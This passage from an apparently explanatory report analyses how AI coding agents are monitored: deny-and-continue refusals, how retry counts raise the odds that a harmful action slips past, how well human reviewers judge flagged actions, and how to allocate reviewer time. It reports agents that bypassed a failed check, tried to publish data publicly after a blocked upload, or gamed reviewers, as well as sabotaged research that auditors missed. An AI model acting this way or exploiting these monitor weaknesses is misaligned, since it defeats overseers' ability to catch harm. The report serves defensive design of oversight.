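Disagreement between runs can be useful, but averaging discards it. Yorke used a separate run to measure how strongly the judge preferred one answer. On a rerun, the outcome changed for 43% of the prompts where the judge had shown no preference, but for only about 5% of those where its preference was strongest. Disagreement between runs therefore suggests that a case is near the judge's decision boundary. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) uses a related idea, estimating a judge's confidence from simulated annotators to decide when to trust which judge.

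Rerunning the monitor helps most when it returns only a yes or a no. Five runs give a rough scale from zero to five flags, and the company can use labelled cases to estimate how often actions with each number of flags are harmful. It should then apply its cost-based thresholds instead of taking a majority vote. Suppose 0.5% of the actions with one flag in five are harmful. A majority vote would allow them all, but the invented company should escalate them, because its band starts at 0.1% with a perfect reviewer.

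With a graded monitor, disagreement between runs can help the company choose what to do next. If five runs score an action anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the monitor can't judge the record reliably, and a stronger one may do better. If all five return about 0.5, the record may not contain the answer, in which case asking the user is better than asking another model.

Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence. In one of Weng and colleagues' cases, an agent had correctly refused a clearly illegal request, yet the judge labeled the record unsafe in every run. The verdict changed to "safe" when the researchers moved the policy's exceptions to the front, although no exception applied to the case. Running the original prompt more times would only have made the wrong verdict look more certain.

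It is also easy to make a monitor more repeatable without making it more accurate. In Yorke's study, judges that reasoned before answering changed 18–21% of their outcomes on a rerun, while those that returned only a label changed 2–7%. The label-only judges were also missing some of the other instructions, and they called far more ties. A company that chose the monitor whose outcomes changed least on a rerun might end up with one that consistently makes the same mistakes.

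### Refusing the action and asking for another

When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent keeps working, an approach Anthropic calls deny-and-continue. The system tells the agent why it blocked the action and instructs it to look for a safer path, not a way around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. If the agent is running without anyone to ask, the system ends the process.

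Codex works similarly. In the OpenAI snapshot described earlier, it found a safer path after 4 of 7 refusals. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex recovers from more than half of refusals across OpenAI's internal use.

A second attempt can succeed without anyone settling the original question. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent is refused permission to delete them on a shared server. It could delete only the copies on the user's own machine, which the request clearly covered, and then ask about the others.

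At Claude Code's false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 reviewed actions has about a one in three chance of at least one wrongful refusal. If each refusal ended the session, long tasks would often fail for no reason. Anthropic explains that with deny-and-continue, a false positive usually leads to just one retry.

Suppose a successful retry costs the invented company $1, and its agents recover from wrongful refusals 4 times in 7, the rate at which Codex recovered from refusals in the snapshot. The average cost of a wrongful refusal then falls from $50 to about $22. The 4-in-7 rate is rough, because it comes from only seven refusals, some of them presumably justified.

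### What the retries cost

Every retry is also another chance for a harmful action to pass. If the monitor misses a share m of harmful actions and the attempts are independent, then:

chance that at least one of k attempts passes = 1 − (1 − m)^k

At the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured on real overstepping actions, this comes to 43% for three attempts. If errors repeat from one attempt to the next, the chance is lower. The middle column below assumes that the miss rate varies between cases following a beta distribution, with a correlation of 0.6 between the outcomes of two attempts at the same harmful goal.

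| Attempts | Independent | Correlation of 0.6 | Same outcome every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 43% | 26% | 17% |
| 20 | 98% | 40% | 17% |

Correlation is likely because most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudging whether the user had consented, and the user's words don't change between attempts. If the classifier has decided that "clean up the PR" does not permit overwriting shared history, it will probably decide the same about a nearly identical command.

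But an agent that has just been refused doesn't usually submit the same command again. It reads the reason and changes its plan, sometimes for the worse. In Anthropic's incident log, an agent whose deployment had failed a preliminary check tried again with an option that skipped the check. In the case of the failed upload to a company drive, the agent then tried to publish the report on a public site. The classifier blocked both attempts. Both agents were reacting to ordinary failures rather than refusals, but the cases show that a second attempt can be more dangerous than the first. The reason for a refusal may also help an agent produce something that looks acceptable without being any safer, and Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI watches for attempts to game the reviewing agent. The independent column is therefore not an upper limit.

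Whether to allow retries depends on the costs. Let B′ be the cost of a wrongful refusal when the agent can retry, and g the chance that a harmful action eventually gets through. Allowing retries costs less than refusing for good when:

(1 − p) · (B − B′) > p · g · M

In the bad case, a harmful agent always tries again for the same result. A limit of three refusals in a row gives it two more attempts after the first refusal, so g is 31% if the attempts are independent. The invented company should then allow retries only when p, the chance that the action is harmful, is below about 0.9%. The middle band qualifies at 0.5%, and refusing everything in it would cost about $70,000 a day with retries, compared with $94,550 without. In the high band, where 8% of actions are harmful, retries would raise the daily cost from $4,600 to about $27,000.

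An agent that has merely overstepped will often accept the reason for a refusal and do something harmless. If only one in ten such agents tries again for the harmful result, g falls to about 3% and the limit on p rises to about 8%. A company should therefore measure what its agents do after a refusal. For actions where a miss would cost $1 million, the limit on p is only about 0.09% even with the more compliant agent, so the company should bring in a person after a single refusal.

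### Counting attempts across a session

A limit on consecutive refusals is not enough. OpenAI notes that any outcome other than a refusal resets Codex's count. Agents do plenty of harmless work between doubtful actions, so the count can return to zero while an agent is still pursuing the result that the monitor refused.

Both products therefore have a second limit. Claude Code's limit is twenty refusals in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after ten refusals in the last 50 reviews, counting only work done in response to a single message. A session total eventually stops a long run of harmless work, though at a 0.4% false positive rate this takes about 5,000 reviewed actions. A rolling window doesn't penalise long sessions, but old refusals drop out of the count.

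Twenty attempts are a lot for a dangerous action. Even with the correlation of 0.6, a harmful aim would succeed in 40% of cases before the session reached that limit. A company can keep this overall limit to catch sessions that have gone badly wrong and add stricter limits for particular types of action, such as one refusal for sending data outside the organisation. The counts should carry over when the work continues in a new session or passes to another agent. These limits don't prevent harm spread over many small steps that each pass the monitor.

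### Keeping the refused attempt as evidence

A refusal is also evidence about whatever the agent tries next. Suppose the invented company's monitor has Claude Code's error rates, so it refuses 83% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. A refusal then multiplies the odds of harm by about 208, raising them from about 1:5,000 to about 1:24. If the agent then tries something similar and the monitor approves it, the odds fall to about 1:140, or a 0.7% chance of harm.

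That is still seven times the 0.1% threshold above which the company should send cases to a perfect reviewer. Without a record of the refusal, the system would have estimated the chance of harm at 0.003% and allowed the action. The calculation assumes that both attempts seek the same result and that the monitor's errors are independent, so the true figure will differ. If the agent has switched to something plainly harmless, the new action doesn't need review.

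Anthropic returns refusals to the agent as tool results, but deliberately removes tool results from the classifier's input. Unless the system passes the refusal on in some other way, the classifier can't use it as evidence when it evaluates the second attempt. To avoid exposing the classifier to hostile instructions, the system can write its own short record of the refused command and the rule it broke.

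Codex keeps up to ten recent refusals in each thread, mainly so that the user can overrule one. OpenAI limits the user's approval to one retry of the exact action, and the reviewing agent can still refuse that retry. A person who takes over after the third refusal should see all three attempts in order, because the last one may look reasonable on its own.

Refused attempts also provide harmful examples, which companies find hard to collect. Anthropic drew its test set of 52 real overstepping actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. If a system keeps only the attempt that finally passed, it loses those examples.

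## How well people judge flagged cases

The cost calculations so far assumed either a perfect reviewer or one who catches half of the harmful actions. Even half seems too optimistic for users who approve an agent's commands while they work.

### The study with 1,053 testers

Before making Claude Code's classifier the default in August 2026, Anthropic compared it with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and had them approve or reject an agent's commands as they worked. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

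The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had rejected. If the testers had checked everything the classifier let through, they would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

People also got worse as sessions went on. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rejection rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain only part of the poor result, because people approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Some of the drop may also be a selection effect, if the testers who clicked fastest saw the most prompts.

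The testers had less reason to be careful than most users. They worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what the vendor was measuring, so many probably concentrated on the coding. Someone protecting their own production database might do much better. But these commands were clearly dangerous, and cases in the middle band are harder to judge.

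Anthropic was also evaluating its own product while making it the default. It published no false positive rates from this study, and a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Excessive blocking is a minor worry for the classifier, which had a 0.4% false positive rate on staff traffic in an earlier test, but there is no equivalent figure for the testers.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work.

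Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In their earlier account, Anthropic's engineers wrote that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, but the study suggests that few people check that carefully.

### Approving a command or approving a plan

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.98% at the invented company's base rate. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands.

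The form of the question may explain part of this difference. A plan describes what the agent will do in terms the user can compare with what they wanted, while a command prompt interrupts the work to show one step, often in code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information than any other common design. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

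Users may also reject a plan because they want a different approach, which is easy to ask for before work has started, so the 39% is not a detection rate. Testing whether people notice danger better in plans would take a study like the one above, with a dangerous step planted in a plan. Until then, a company has some reason, though not a strong one, to ask users about plans where it can. For example, a user who said "clean up old branches" will probably learn more from a list of the branches to be deleted than from the command that deletes them.

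People who receive too many prompts find ways to stop them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A company calibrating a monitor should therefore be wary of using previously approved actions as harmless examples.

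Asking people less often does not necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day in a session of about 11 minutes. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of that overreach. For a second group, a model allowed 8 actions and escalated the other 10, including all 7 that overreached. This group blocked only 53.9% of the overreach.

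Some of those approvals were reasonable. In the second group, 84% accepted a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 30% accepted a public post saying that the user was travelling. Users are entitled to accept a helpful extra, and their approval counts as consent if they understand the request. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the overreach.

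### Trained reviewers and rare cases

Judging queued cases is a reviewer's whole job, so a prompt doesn't interrupt them the way it interrupts a user at the keyboard. Reviewers can read more of the record, but they don't know what the user had in mind. They also see a long run of harmless cases, which causes a separate problem.

People miss things more often when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original laboratory experiment, in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

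In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found the same pattern among specialists doing their normal work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into a hospital's screening queue, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, with cancer in half the cases, and missed 12%. All six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, so those 7 were visible.

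The second reading took place in a laboratory with no patient waiting for a result, so rarity was not the only difference. But readers should have been more motivated in the clinic, so a lack of motivation probably doesn't explain the extra misses there. The comparison is relevant to the invented company because about 0.5% of its middle-band actions are harmful, a rate between the clinic's usual 0.3% and the 1% during the study.

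*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they would report one, but their ability to distinguish targets from everything else did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may exaggerate the effect.

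Reviewers are partly right to need more evidence when harm is rare, because a suspicious sign is then more likely to be a false alarm. How much more they should need depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. With no further check available, the invented company should block any action with more than a 0.5% chance of being harmful. A reviewer who refuses only when harm seems more likely than not is using a threshold of 50%, which is a hundred times higher. "Is this harmful?" is therefore a poor question to give reviewers. It is better to give them a rule for what they need to see before approving, such as "approve deleting shared data only if the user named that data".

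Alarm fatigue is a related problem, in which people stop responding properly to alarms after too many false ones. The term comes from hospitals, but users of AI agents show similar behaviour. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. It attributed 105 of them partly to user review, and in 80 of those cases users had let actions run without prompts. The decline over a session in Anthropic's study also fits alarm fatigue, though the testers may also have learned to expect harmless commands.

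### Reading an agent's record

People still miss problems when they have more time and a longer record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people reviewed lists of an agent's steps. They missed errors and felt overwhelmed by the detail. Summaries could hide the errors, and a redesigned display increased people's confidence, especially when they were wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent whose output sometimes contained hidden defects. They were often highly confident while missing the defects, partly because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 auditors spent 90 minutes on each record and were not significantly better than chance at recognising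 deliberately sabotaged research.

A middle-band reviewer only has to be more accurate than the monitor on the cases the monitor is unsure about. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that people can do this. They built a model at Google DeepMind that checked whether sentences from Gemini's answers were factually accurate. Overall, the model was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority verdict of several crowd workers was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, the crowd workers were right 71.3% of the time and the model only 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

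The result does not hold for every task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar division of work on questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, lay people were right 28.4% of the time and the model 37.7%. Experts would presumably have done better on the science. More worrying for monitoring, the model's confidence on the deception tasks predicted its errors no better than chance, so a middle band based on such a score would not pick out the cases the monitor is likely to get wrong.

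Fact-checkers can look up evidence that the model missed, and people reviewing agent actions need similar access to outside information. Reviewers who see only the monitor's input may have no advantage over the monitor. They can answer questions that the monitor can't if they are able to check who owns a computing job or ask the user what "clean up" meant.

### What to show the reviewer

The same reviewer can judge a case much better or worse depending on what the display shows. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested actions that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing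 in the request reveals the problem.

Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, using one of four displays. Half of the proposed actions were harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
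| The user's instructions and a log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last display only added a statement connecting facts already shown, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Its advantage over the log is uncertain, because the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points with a range that includes zero. It gave no advantage when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps.

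If these rates held for the invented company's middle band, replacing the short description with the last display would cut the daily cost of reviewers' mistakes from about $57,000 to about $35,000. The true figures would differ because harmful actions are much rarer in the company's queue than in the study.

A review screen should therefore start by quoting the user's exact words, then show the command that will run and what it will change. Each statement about the consequences should link to the log entry behind it, and the screen should show when an entry is missing. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether the user could undo the action. The statements about consequences should be based only on recorded events, never on the agent's own description, for the same reason that Claude Code's classifier does not read the agent's prose. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident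 but wrong summary could mislead reviewers, so reviewers need to be able to check it.

### Whether to show the monitor's score

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it properly. Jain and colleagues measured it by giving crowd workers nine kinds of help from the fact-checking model, on the sentences where it was least confident. People who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts were correct about 85% of the time when the model was right, but when it was wrong they did significantly worse than people who had no help.

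Showing workers the model's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning, verdict or confidence, was the only kind of help that improved accuracy overall. It raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right, and they did no worse than without help when it was wrong. After the workers had gained practice, this evidence stopped helping, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

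Monitors should therefore point reviewers to the relevant part of the record without giving a conclusion. The company needs the score to route the case, but the reviewer doesn't need to see it, and a score of 0.5 could mislead them into thinking the odds are even. Reviewers who do need the monitor's assessment, for example to investigate its mistakes, should record their own judgement first.

### Adding known harmful cases to the queue

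If reviewers miss harmful cases because they rarely see them, a company can make such cases more common by adding synthetic ones. Airport screening systems similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and notify screeners that an image was artificial as soon as they detect it. Airports use this mainly to train and assess staff, but it may also improve detection of real threats.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for letters on a screen. Adding extra targets throughout the task helped the students find more of the real ones. In one experiment, the share they found rose from 68% to 76%. But when students were looking for two letters and the extra targets were all the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. Reviewers who see only test cases about deleted databases may therefore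 get no better at noticing an agent that misread the user's consent.

The test cases should come from real incidents and refused attempts, and should cover each kind of harm that matters. Evans and colleagues show how to insert them. They gave each test mammogram a fictitious name and number, kept it out of official records, and told a radiologist it was a test only if the radiologist tried to report it as abnormal. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. For an AI agent, the company must also make sure that approving a test case cannot make the action run.

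If the invented company adds 100 such cases to the 1,900 in its daily queue, the share of harmful cases rises from 0.5% to about 5.5%, and the extra reviews cost $1,000 a day. If reviewers also become more suspicious and refuse one more harmless action in every hundred, that costs about another $950 a day. The scheme would pay for itself if it helped reviewers catch one more real harmful action about every five days.

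Whether it would do so is uncertain. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study of seven possible remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but the letters in their study were easy to identify once found. Caruso and colleagues found a larger bias against reporting targets in studies where people were told after every case whether they had been right, probably because this kept reminding them how rare targets were. Reviewers should learn the answer to each test case, but they don't need confirmation every time they correctly approve something harmless.

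### Using two independent readers

Two reviewers can catch each other's mistakes if neither sees the other's answer first, but the evidence for this is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one laboratory study in which a second reader reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases gave no better sensitivity than having two readers.

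At the invented company's prices, having a second reviewer check everything the first approved would not save money. Suppose each reviewer catches half of the harmful actions and clears 95% of the harmless ones. The second reviewer would prevent about $22,500 of harm a day, but the extra reviews and wrongful blocks would cost about the same. If both reviewers tended to miss the same cases, the second would prevent less harm and the company would lose money.

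Using two reviewers makes more sense when misses and wrongful blocks are both expensive and someone else can settle the reviewers' disagreements. For example, suppose an urgent security fix has a 1% chance of being harmful, a miss would cost $100,000, and a wrongful block would cost $5,000. With one such reviewer, the expected cost is about $760. With two who make independent errors, and a system owner who correctly settles disagreements for $50 each, it falls to about $290.

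How disagreements are handled matters more than the number of reviewers. Majority voting worked well for Jain and colleagues, where calling a true sentence false was as bad as calling a false one true. When a miss is 200 times as bad as a wrongful block, majority voting is a bad rule because it can overrule the one reviewer who noticed a problem. The dissenting reviewer should instead name the evidence that worried them, and whoever decides should look at that evidence first.

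### When the reviewer cannot tell

Reviewers need a way to say that the record doesn't settle the case. Without one, they have to guess, and the company will log the guess as a decision. Jain and colleagues let their raters answer "Can't confidently assess", but asked them to avoid that answer and counted it as an error. That is reasonable in an accuracy test, but a company that judged reviewers the same way would discourage them from admitting doubt.

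The reviewer should also record why they can't tell, because that determines who decides next. If a log is missing, an engineer may be able to retrieve it. If it's clear what the action does but not whether it was permitted, the question should go to the user, or to the owner if the action affects someone else's files. A case that needs specialist knowledge should go to a specialist. If the user is the suspected attacker, their answer can't be relied on, so the security team should decide.

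Treating every unknown case as harmful is simple but can keep agents from finishing harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that reports "unknown" separately from "violation". When they removed some of its records and blocked every unknown action, agents completed only 76.7% of their harmless tasks. The researchers suggest sending unknown cases to a person with a note of what is missing.

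When nobody can supply a missing fact in time, someone must still make the final decision. A company can name a person on duty for each type of action and set a default for them to apply, such as refusing anything irreversible. It should keep these cases separate from approvals and refusals. If many of them lack the same information, recording that information will help more than hiring better reviewers.

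### Whether flags should be rarer and more reliable

OpenAI chose fewer, more reliable flags for the model that reviews its engineers' code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that people will ignore or switch off a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so one that catches somewhat fewer bugs can prevent more harm. They give a formula for the value of a comment:

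value = P(correct) · cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) · cost of a false alarm

Engineers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of reactions to its comments are positive. These figures suggest that people still take the comments seriously, though an engineer may change code to satisfy the reviewer even when nothing was wrong. The figures also don't measure how many bugs the reviewer failed to comment on. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

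By the same formula, a much less reliable flag can be worthwhile when a miss is expensive. In the invented company's middle band, only about 0.5% of flags are correct, but each correct one can save $10,000 and a check costs $10. Sending these cases to a reviewer who makes no mistakes is worthwhile unless each false alarm does more than about $37 of damage, including any loss of the reviewer's attention.

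The mammography study gives a rough idea of that damage. Radiologists' miss rate was 18 percentage points higher when cancer was rare. If a queue full of false alarms raised the miss rate of the company's reviewers by the same amount, they would miss about 1.6 more harmful actions a day. That would cost about $16,000 a day, or less than $9 per false alarm, so the company should still send them the cases.

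If users interrupted at work catch only 13.6% of harmful actions, as the testers did, asking them about a middle-band action prevents about $6 of harm on average, less than the $10 the interruption costs. Users should therefore receive few prompts, mainly questions only they can answer, while a trained team can handle a queue with many more false alarms.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI make a similar distinction. They prefer to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerate false alarms during training, where automated checks grade a model's code and no person reads each flag. A cascade can apply both policies in turn. In the running example, if people review only the cases that the stronger monitor still flags, about 1 in 13 is harmful, instead of about 1 in 210.

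## Dividing limited reviewer time

A reviewer who reads for six hours a day and spends ten minutes on each case gets through 36 cases. Suppose the invented company has four such reviewers, who can read 144 cases a day between them. They start with the 100 high-band actions, because 92 of those are harmless and the system would otherwise block them. That leaves time for 44 of the 1,900 actions in the middle band. If they pick those 44 at random, the number of harmful actions they can expect to see is:

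9 × 44/1,900 ≈ 0.2

At that rate, they would come across about one harmful middle-band action per working week.

The stronger monitor described earlier cut the middle band to 103 cases and kept 8 of the 9 harmful ones. If reviewers read 44 of those 103 at random, they would see about 3.4 harmful actions a day. To see as many without the stronger monitor, the company would need about 19 more reviewers, who would cost $6,840 a day, while the monitor costs $38. Control evaluations, which test how much harm a misbehaving model could do despite a company's safeguards, usually allow human review of only a small share of tasks, and the safety they measure depends heavily on that share.

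Even with the stronger monitor, four reviewers leave 59 of the day's 203 cases unread. If the system blocks these, the wrongful blocks cost about $2,700 a day. A fifth reviewer would read 36 of the 59 cases at $10 each, which costs $360 a day and saves about $1,660. A sixth would read the other 23 and save about $1,060. Both are worth hiring if they judge the cases correctly. A reviewer who misses half of the harmful actions would save nothing here, because blocking an action with an 8% chance of harm is better for the company than trusting that reviewer's approval.

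### Why waiting times rise so steeply

A team that can only just handle the average day will often keep people waiting. The simplest formula for this treats the whole team as one fast reader, with cases that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to read:

mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Six reviewers can read 216 cases a day. If 203 arrive, the average case spends 1/13 of a working day waiting and being read, which is about half an hour when the day has six hours of reading. If arrivals rise by 5%, to 213, spare capacity falls from 13 cases a day to about 3, and the average time rises to about two hours. Five reviewers can read only 180 cases a day, so even with 203 arrivals their backlog grows by 23 a day.

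A single absence has a lasting effect for the same reason. If one of the six reviewers is away for a day, the other five finish the day 23 cases behind, and the full team needs nearly two days to clear the backlog.

A seventh reviewer would cut the average time to about 15 minutes, with or without the extra 5%. (The formula gives less than ten minutes, which is impossible because one person takes ten minutes to read a case. Treating the reviewers separately corrects this and barely changes the figures for six.) Over a day, the seventh reviewer would save agents and users about 66 hours of waiting. The extra reviewer costs $360 a day, which is worthwhile if an hour's delay costs more than about $5.50.

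The formula counts only the hours when people are reading. If the company's agents work around the clock, about 150 of the day's 203 cases will be waiting when the reviewers arrive in the morning, and reading those takes more than four hours. A company that holds actions overnight needs reviewers on a night shift, or other work for its agents to do while they wait.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a backlog in reviewing training environments, which are tasks that a model practises and is scored on. A flawed environment can teach a model to cheat. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge each one that the automated checks flagged, and problems appeared faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April, the company stopped all changes to these environments for about a month.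 It flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after someone had fixed them.

Stopping new arrivals shortens the queue, but a company that holds its agents' actions for review would have to stop the agents to do it. Reviewers can also shorten the queue less honestly, by closing cases too readily. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correctly flagged environments as false positives, so flawed ones stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic does not attribute these errors to workload, but a manager who sees a backlog suddenly shrink should check whether reviewers are still investigating cases.

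### Choosing which cases to read

When reviewers can't read everything, the order in which they read matters as much as their number. Four actions awaiting approval at the invented company show how much the common rules differ:

| Waiting action | Chance of harm | Cost of a miss | Cost of a wrongful block | Expected harm if it runs | Most that a review could save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | 60% | $500 | $50 | $300 | $20 |
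| Ordinary high-band action | 8% | $10,000 | $50 | $800 | $46 |
| Change a customer database | 0.5% | $1,000,000 | $50 | $5,000 | $50 |
| Apply an urgent security fix | 1% | $100,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The last column gives the loss from the best decision the system could make without a person. Even a perfect reviewer could prevent no more than this loss.

**Highest score first** puts the temporary files at the top. This rule is common because it needs only a monitor that ranks cases correctly. But the files are hardly worth a reviewer's time, since blocking the deletion costs only $20 on average.

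**Highest expected harm first** puts the customer database at the top. This order suits actions that have already run, as long as someone can still limit the damage. If an agent has leaked a password, a quick review lets the company change it. But once an agent has published a customer list, most of the damage is done, and the reviewer might achieve more on a smaller problem that is still getting worse.

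For actions that are still waiting to run, expected harm is a misleading guide to where reviewers should spend their time. The system can remove the $5,000 risk to the database by blocking the change, which costs about $50, so a review can save at most that $50.

Ranking by **greatest value of a second opinion first** puts the security fix at the top. Allowing it carries a $1,000 risk and blocking it would cost even more, so a reliable answer is worth a lot. This is the ranking used earlier for a queue that is too long, and it requires estimates of the chance of harm, both costs and the reviewer's accuracy. If the reviewer catches half of the harmful actions and clears 95% of the harmless ones, reviewing the security fix still saves about $240 after the reviewer's errors and fee. The other three actions are not worth that reviewer's time, and the system should block them.

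Cases also differ in length, so reviewers should rank them by the saving per minute. A case worth $40 that takes ten minutes to read should come before one worth $60 that takes half an hour.

A company that can't estimate all these quantities can sort its queue by type of action, then by score within each type. This loses some precision but avoids the worst mistake in the table, which is reviewing temporary files while an urgent fix waits.

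**Oldest first** ignores the stakes. It is fair to users, and every case gets an answer as long as the team can keep up. Once arrivals exceed capacity, each new case waits behind the whole backlog, however urgent it is. With five reviewers, the invented company's backlog reaches 460 cases after 20 working days, and a new case waits more than two and a half days. Under a rule that ranks by value, important cases still get quick answers, but the least important ones may never get one. Age is better as a tie-breaker, or as a reason to move a case up shortly before a deadline, such as when a backup expires.

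**A reserved random share** is the part of reviewers' time set aside for cases picked at random, which can deter misuse and reveal harm that scored too low to be reviewed. If the company reserves 5% of its 144 daily reviews, it gives up about 7 ranked reviews a day, worth about $46 each, or roughly $320 in total. It should expect to catch little harm this way, since 7 cases drawn each day from all 100,000 actions would include a harmful one about once every two years.

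### What Anthropic reviews by hand

Few companies publish how much of their agents' work people actually read. Anthropic is an exception. Its February 2026 Risk Report had a section on automated offline monitoring of Claude Code use inside the company. In an April update on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave detailed sampling rates for two monitors, both based on Claude Opus 4.6. One reads only what the agent's model wrote, including its reasoning, and the other also reads the prompts:

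| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Exchanges in which the most common agent software takes an action | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02% |
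| Anything that the output-only monitor flags | Prompt and output | All |

These rates apply to most internal users. Checking a quarter of exchanges covers far more than a quarter of long runs. If an agent acts ten times, there is a 94% chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten exchanges, and a sampled exchange's prompt usually contains much of what happened before it. At a rate of 0.2%, the chance of sampling at least one of the ten is about 2%.

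The monitor that reads prompts flagged about 1% of the traffic it checked. An automated second stage removes 95% of those flags, and a researcher then gets about 30 summaries a week from software that summarises long records. Across both monitors, researchers review about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) by hand each week.

One person at the hypothetical company, spending ten minutes on each trajectory, would need just over eight hours to review fifty a week. Shenoy and colleagues gave their auditors 90 minutes per record. At that rate, fifty trajectories would take 75 hours, which is a week of reading for two or three people.

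Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers the same system in more detail. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) both quote sampling rates from it that match the April figures and put manual review at about 50 trajectories a week. The main changes they describe are that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the prompts, and that the 0.02% sample is not taken consistently. According to ai.rud.is, about half of the text that the common agent software processes at some point reaches the monitor that reads prompts. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents.

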